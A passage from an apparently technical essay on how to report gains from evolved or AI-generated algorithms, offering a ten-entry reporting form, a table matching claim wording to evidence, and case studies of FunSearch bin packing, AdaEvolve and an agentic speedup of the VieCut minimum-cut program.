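Monitoring is less reliable when users may be hostile, because they can manipulate it. A hostile user who controls the recent items can send 1s and 99s until an adaptive packing rule adjusts to that mix, then send only 1s. If the system automatically returns to the specialised program after each alarm, the user can cause the same loss again. A service open to hostile users therefore needs a program with a proven worst-case limit, or at least a cap on the resources each customer's requests can use. It can still use the specialised program for customers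 it trusts.

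## How to report the result

A published result should give readers enough detail to work out whether the gain would carry over to their own inputs.

### A form with ten entries

1. The scope of the claim in one sentence, with the problem, the inputs, the measure, the baseline and the size of the gain.
2. The instance generator's code and the value of every parameter. For recorded data, give the source and dates.
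3. The instances used for the search, for choosing the winner and for the final test, with any overlap.
4. The number of candidate programs in all runs, including the runs that failed.
5. The baselines, and how much tuning each one received on which instances.
6. The results for each family of instances, with their spread and the number of wins, ties and losses.
7. The smallest and largest sizes tested, and how the gain changes between them.
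8. The worst instance found, the search method and the hours spent looking.
9. Any proven bounds, with the computing model they assume, or "none known".
10. The time and memory that the program and the baseline need, and the full cost of the search.

The first entry is best written last, because the other nine determine how broad it can be. "Not tested" is an acceptable answer to any of them.

Percentages need particular care. In scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines, Cheng and colleagues found extra savings of up to 35% on a single workload but only 6% on average. In the same paper, they report the gain in transaction scheduling as 34% in one place and 60% in another. Most of that gap may come from using different measures, since a system that finishes a batch in 37% less time handles about 60% more transactions per hour.

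### Matching the wording to the evidence

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better than B on these instances | Both programs' scores on a named list of instances | The transaction scheduler on five workloads |
| Better than B on this distribution | Fresh instances from one generator, and a gain well above the sampling error | c12 against Best-Fit on uniform lists of 500 items |
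| Better than B on the distributions tested | The same evidence for each distribution, with the program unchanged and every loss listed | Baek's inventory algorithm against tuned policies |
| Better worst-case guarantee than B | A proven bound that is lower than B's | Refined Harmonic Match against Harmonic |
| Better than B on every input, or at least never worse | A proof that compares the two programs input by input | Running both packing rules and keeping the better result |

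Every row names a baseline because c12 beats Best-Fit but loses to a tuned two-threshold rule on the same lists. The last two rows are different claims, since a program with a better guarantee can still do worse on particular inputs. "Better on every input" is almost never literally true. For example, every packing rule uses one bin for a list with one item, so a new rule can at best match or beat the baseline on every input.

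If an adversarial search finds no loss, a writer can add a sentence such as "we found no loss in six hours of searching", but the claim in the last row still needs a proof.

### Two headline claims rewritten

FunSearch's creators wrote that their packing rules improve on traditional ones for "well-studied distributions of interest". A fuller version for c12 might read:

> On lists of 120 to 1,000 items with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins of 150, c12 used 0.5% to 2.4% fewer bins than Best-Fit. A simple rule with two tuned thresholds used 0.7% fewer bins than c12 on lists of 500 items. On lists shorter than about 90 items, c12 does worse than Best-Fit on average. If all sizes lie between 65 and 71, c12 can need twice as many bins as Best-Fit. No useful worst-case bound is known for c12.

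c14 needs a statement of its own.

The second claim is that evolved programs for computer systems score 12% to 60% higher than human designs. Zhou and colleagues cite this range for the AdaEvolve system's best scores on four tasks. The figures in *AdaEvolve* (2026), which introduced the system, suggest that the range comes from the best of three runs with GPT-5. The paper covers seven systems tasks, and the table gives the gain over the human baseline on each.

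| Task | Best of three runs | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 60% | 58% |
| Model placement | 20% | 20% |
| Expert balancing | 15% | 6% |
| Ordering data for language-model queries | 12% | 8% |
| Network congestion control | 91% | 81% |
| Repairing network measurements | 16% | 16% |
| Data transfer between clouds | 2% worse | 6% worse |

The first four rows give the range of 12% to 60%. With means instead of best runs, the range is 6% to 58%. The range leaves out the system's largest gain as well as its only loss, so the choice of tasks did not simply favor the system.

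Scores can also be ambiguous. In the version of the expert-balancing task that Cheng and colleagues describe, the score is the average of how evenly the program spreads the load and how fast it runs, so a 15% gain could come from either.

This is the form for the AdaEvolve result, filled in from the paper's main text. (An appendix describes the tasks further.)

| Entry | Main text of *AdaEvolve* |
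|---|---|
| Scope | Seven tasks from a named benchmark suite; which workloads the gains cover is **not stated** |
| Generator and parameters | **Not stated**, although the code is public |
| Instances in each role | One evaluator for scoring; a separate final test is **not stated** |
| Candidates | 100 iterations per run, with three runs for each of two language models |
| Baselines | The best human result for each task; its tuning is **not stated** |
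| Results and spread | Mean, standard deviation and best of three runs; results by workload are **not stated** |
| Sizes | **Not stated** |
| Worst instance found | **Not stated** |
| Proven bounds | **Not stated** |
| Time, memory and search cost | Search budget in iterations; the rest is **not stated** |

The paper's purpose explains some of these gaps. It mainly compares AdaEvolve with other search systems, and for that an equal budget matters more than the behaviour of each final program on new workloads. But anyone who quotes the gains as evidence about the programs needs the missing entries. The claim could read:

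> In three runs with GPT-5, AdaEvolve's programs scored on average 6% to 58% higher than human-designed ones on four tasks and 6% lower on a fifth, using the benchmark's own workloads. The main text reports no separate final test and no search for bad workloads. When another team repeated the search with a different model and rejected programs that failed such a check, the gain fell from 50% to 4% in transaction scheduling and from 20% to zero in model placement.

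### Older arguments about testing algorithms

Researchers argued about most of these entries long before language models wrote code. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compared typical experiments to track meets because they show which algorithm is faster but not why. He also thought that benchmarks distort the field. A test problem usually becomes known through a paper about an algorithm that solves it well, and later algorithms have to do well on the same problem to get published. Methods with other strengths drop out, until "problems begin to design algorithms". Evolutionary search is designed to select algorithms by their scores on test problems, and it does so in hours instead of years.

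Hooker wanted controlled experiments that change one feature at a time. One of his examples concerns how backtracking solvers for satisfiability choose the next variable to set. Good rules might work because the remaining problem is more likely to have a solution, or because it is simpler. He and a colleague built models of both explanations and used them to predict which rules would do best. The experiments refuted the first explanation and were consistent with the second. Other published solvers were faster than theirs, so by the usual standards the study had contributed nothing. Herrmann and Pallez's test of a simplified c12 was a similar experiment.

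Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, was more tolerant of competitions. He called the resulting papers "horse race" papers and accepted conclusions limited to their own benchmark, as worded in the first row of the table. One of his ten principles is to report the full story, including the spread of the results and any anomalies.

Two of his complaints apply directly to evolved programs. Authors often report the best of several runs, which is harder to reproduce than the average, beside the running time of a single run. They also tune parameters by hand for each kind of instance and leave the tuning out of the reported time. For an evolved program, most of the unreported time is spent on the search itself.

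Johnson reports one of his own mistakes. In early experiments on lists of 200 items, with item sizes uniform between zero and a full bin, he concluded that Best-Fit was on average 5.6% worse than optimal. Later tests on lists of 100,000 items or more pointed to the correct answer, that this percentage tends to zero as the lists get longer. The form includes instance sizes because of errors like this.

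Hooker and Johnson disagreed about whether papers should report running time. Hooker thought that polishing code wasted researchers' time and that they should measure only what their theory predicts, such as the number of steps in a search. Johnson wanted running times in every paper, because a method that takes fewer steps may take longer on each one. For programs that someone will deploy, Johnson's advice is safer, because evolved programs can be very slow on large workloads. Hooker's concern also matters less now that AI agents can do much of the polishing.

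*Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic Methods* (Barr, Golden and colleagues, 1995) called for full disclosure of experimental conditions. Such norms have spread unevenly. *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (Mendling, Leopold and colleagues) argues that methods are hard to share between branches of computer science mainly because the branches lack a common framework.

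### A recent example: Agentic Algorithm Engineering

Some teams now build parts of this record into the search. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to speed up VieCut, a program that several of them had already tuned extensively by hand. VieCut solves the minimum cut problem, which is to split a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight.

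Before each change, the agent writes down what it expects to improve, by roughly how much and why. It makes one change and runs the program on all 53 instances. It keeps the change only if the geometric mean of the running times falls and the program still finds the same minimum cut as the original on every instance. The agent may not alter the benchmark or the measure, and it logs both failures and successes. It made 44 attempts and kept 23, and the model calls cost about \$350. A person then read every accepted change, since matching outputs on 53 instances does not prove a program correct.

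On one processor thread, the new version was 3.44 times as fast overall. Bader and colleagues also give the result for each family:

| Instances | Speedup on one thread | Speedup on 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 graphs from real networks | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 33 generated graphs | 6.26 | 127 (on the 29 that the original could solve) |

Someone with real networks should therefore expect a speedup of about 1.28 on one thread, not the 3.44 for generated graphs. The overall average depends on how many graphs of each kind are tested. With 43 real graphs and 10 generated ones, the same two speedups would average only about 1.7.

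The logged explanations show why the families differ. The original program's queue had a separate slot for every value up to the size of the minimum cut, and some generated graphs have very large minimum cuts. On one such graph, a different queue reduced the running time from 215 to 3.5 seconds and memory use from 202 to 2.2 gibibytes.

The form would still have gaps. The agent tuned the program on the same 53 instances that produced the reported speedups, so the right wording is "better on these instances". Bader and colleagues say this and leave testing on new instances to future work. They also enlarged each generated family and kept the three graphs on which VieCut, the old version, was slowest, which probably favours the new version.

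### Which entries to fill in first

Developers can fill in much of the form with almost no extra work, because they already know the generator's settings, the number of candidates and what the search cost. The other entries require additional tests, but many of these take little work. The ranking below is a judgement based on what each entry would have revealed in cases from this and earlier sections.

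| Rank | Entry | What it would have revealed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuned baseline | c12 and c14 lose their lead to a simple rule | Minutes on a laptop |
| 2 | Instances in each role, with a fresh final test | A reported gain of 25 points was really 1.6 | A new random seed, or some held-back data |
| 3 | Generator and parameters | A GPU kernel was "374 times faster" because no input was negative | None |
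| 4 | Worst instance found | An expert-balancing program crashes when there are only 8 experts | A few hours of computing |
| 5 | Results by family | VieCut's speedup of 3.44 is 1.28 on real networks | None, if the tests cover several families |
| 6 | Time and memory | 36 of 49 weaknesses in evolved systems code | Little, during tests already planned |
| 7 | Sizes | c12 loses on short lists | A few more runs |
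| 8 | Number of candidates | How much of a winning score could be luck | None |
| 9 | Proven bounds | That most evolved programs have none | One line, unless someone attempts a proof |

The scope sentence has no rank because it follows from the others.

Of these entries, developers are most likely to skip the adversarial search, but it can cost about as much as the evolutionary search. For model placement, Zhou and colleagues' tool used 2.4 hours of processor time and \$8.95 in model calls, while Cheng and colleagues list a cost of at most \$15 for evolving a program for the same task. Reviewers could reasonably require the free entries and a tuned baseline in every paper, and an adversarial search when someone plans to deploy the program.
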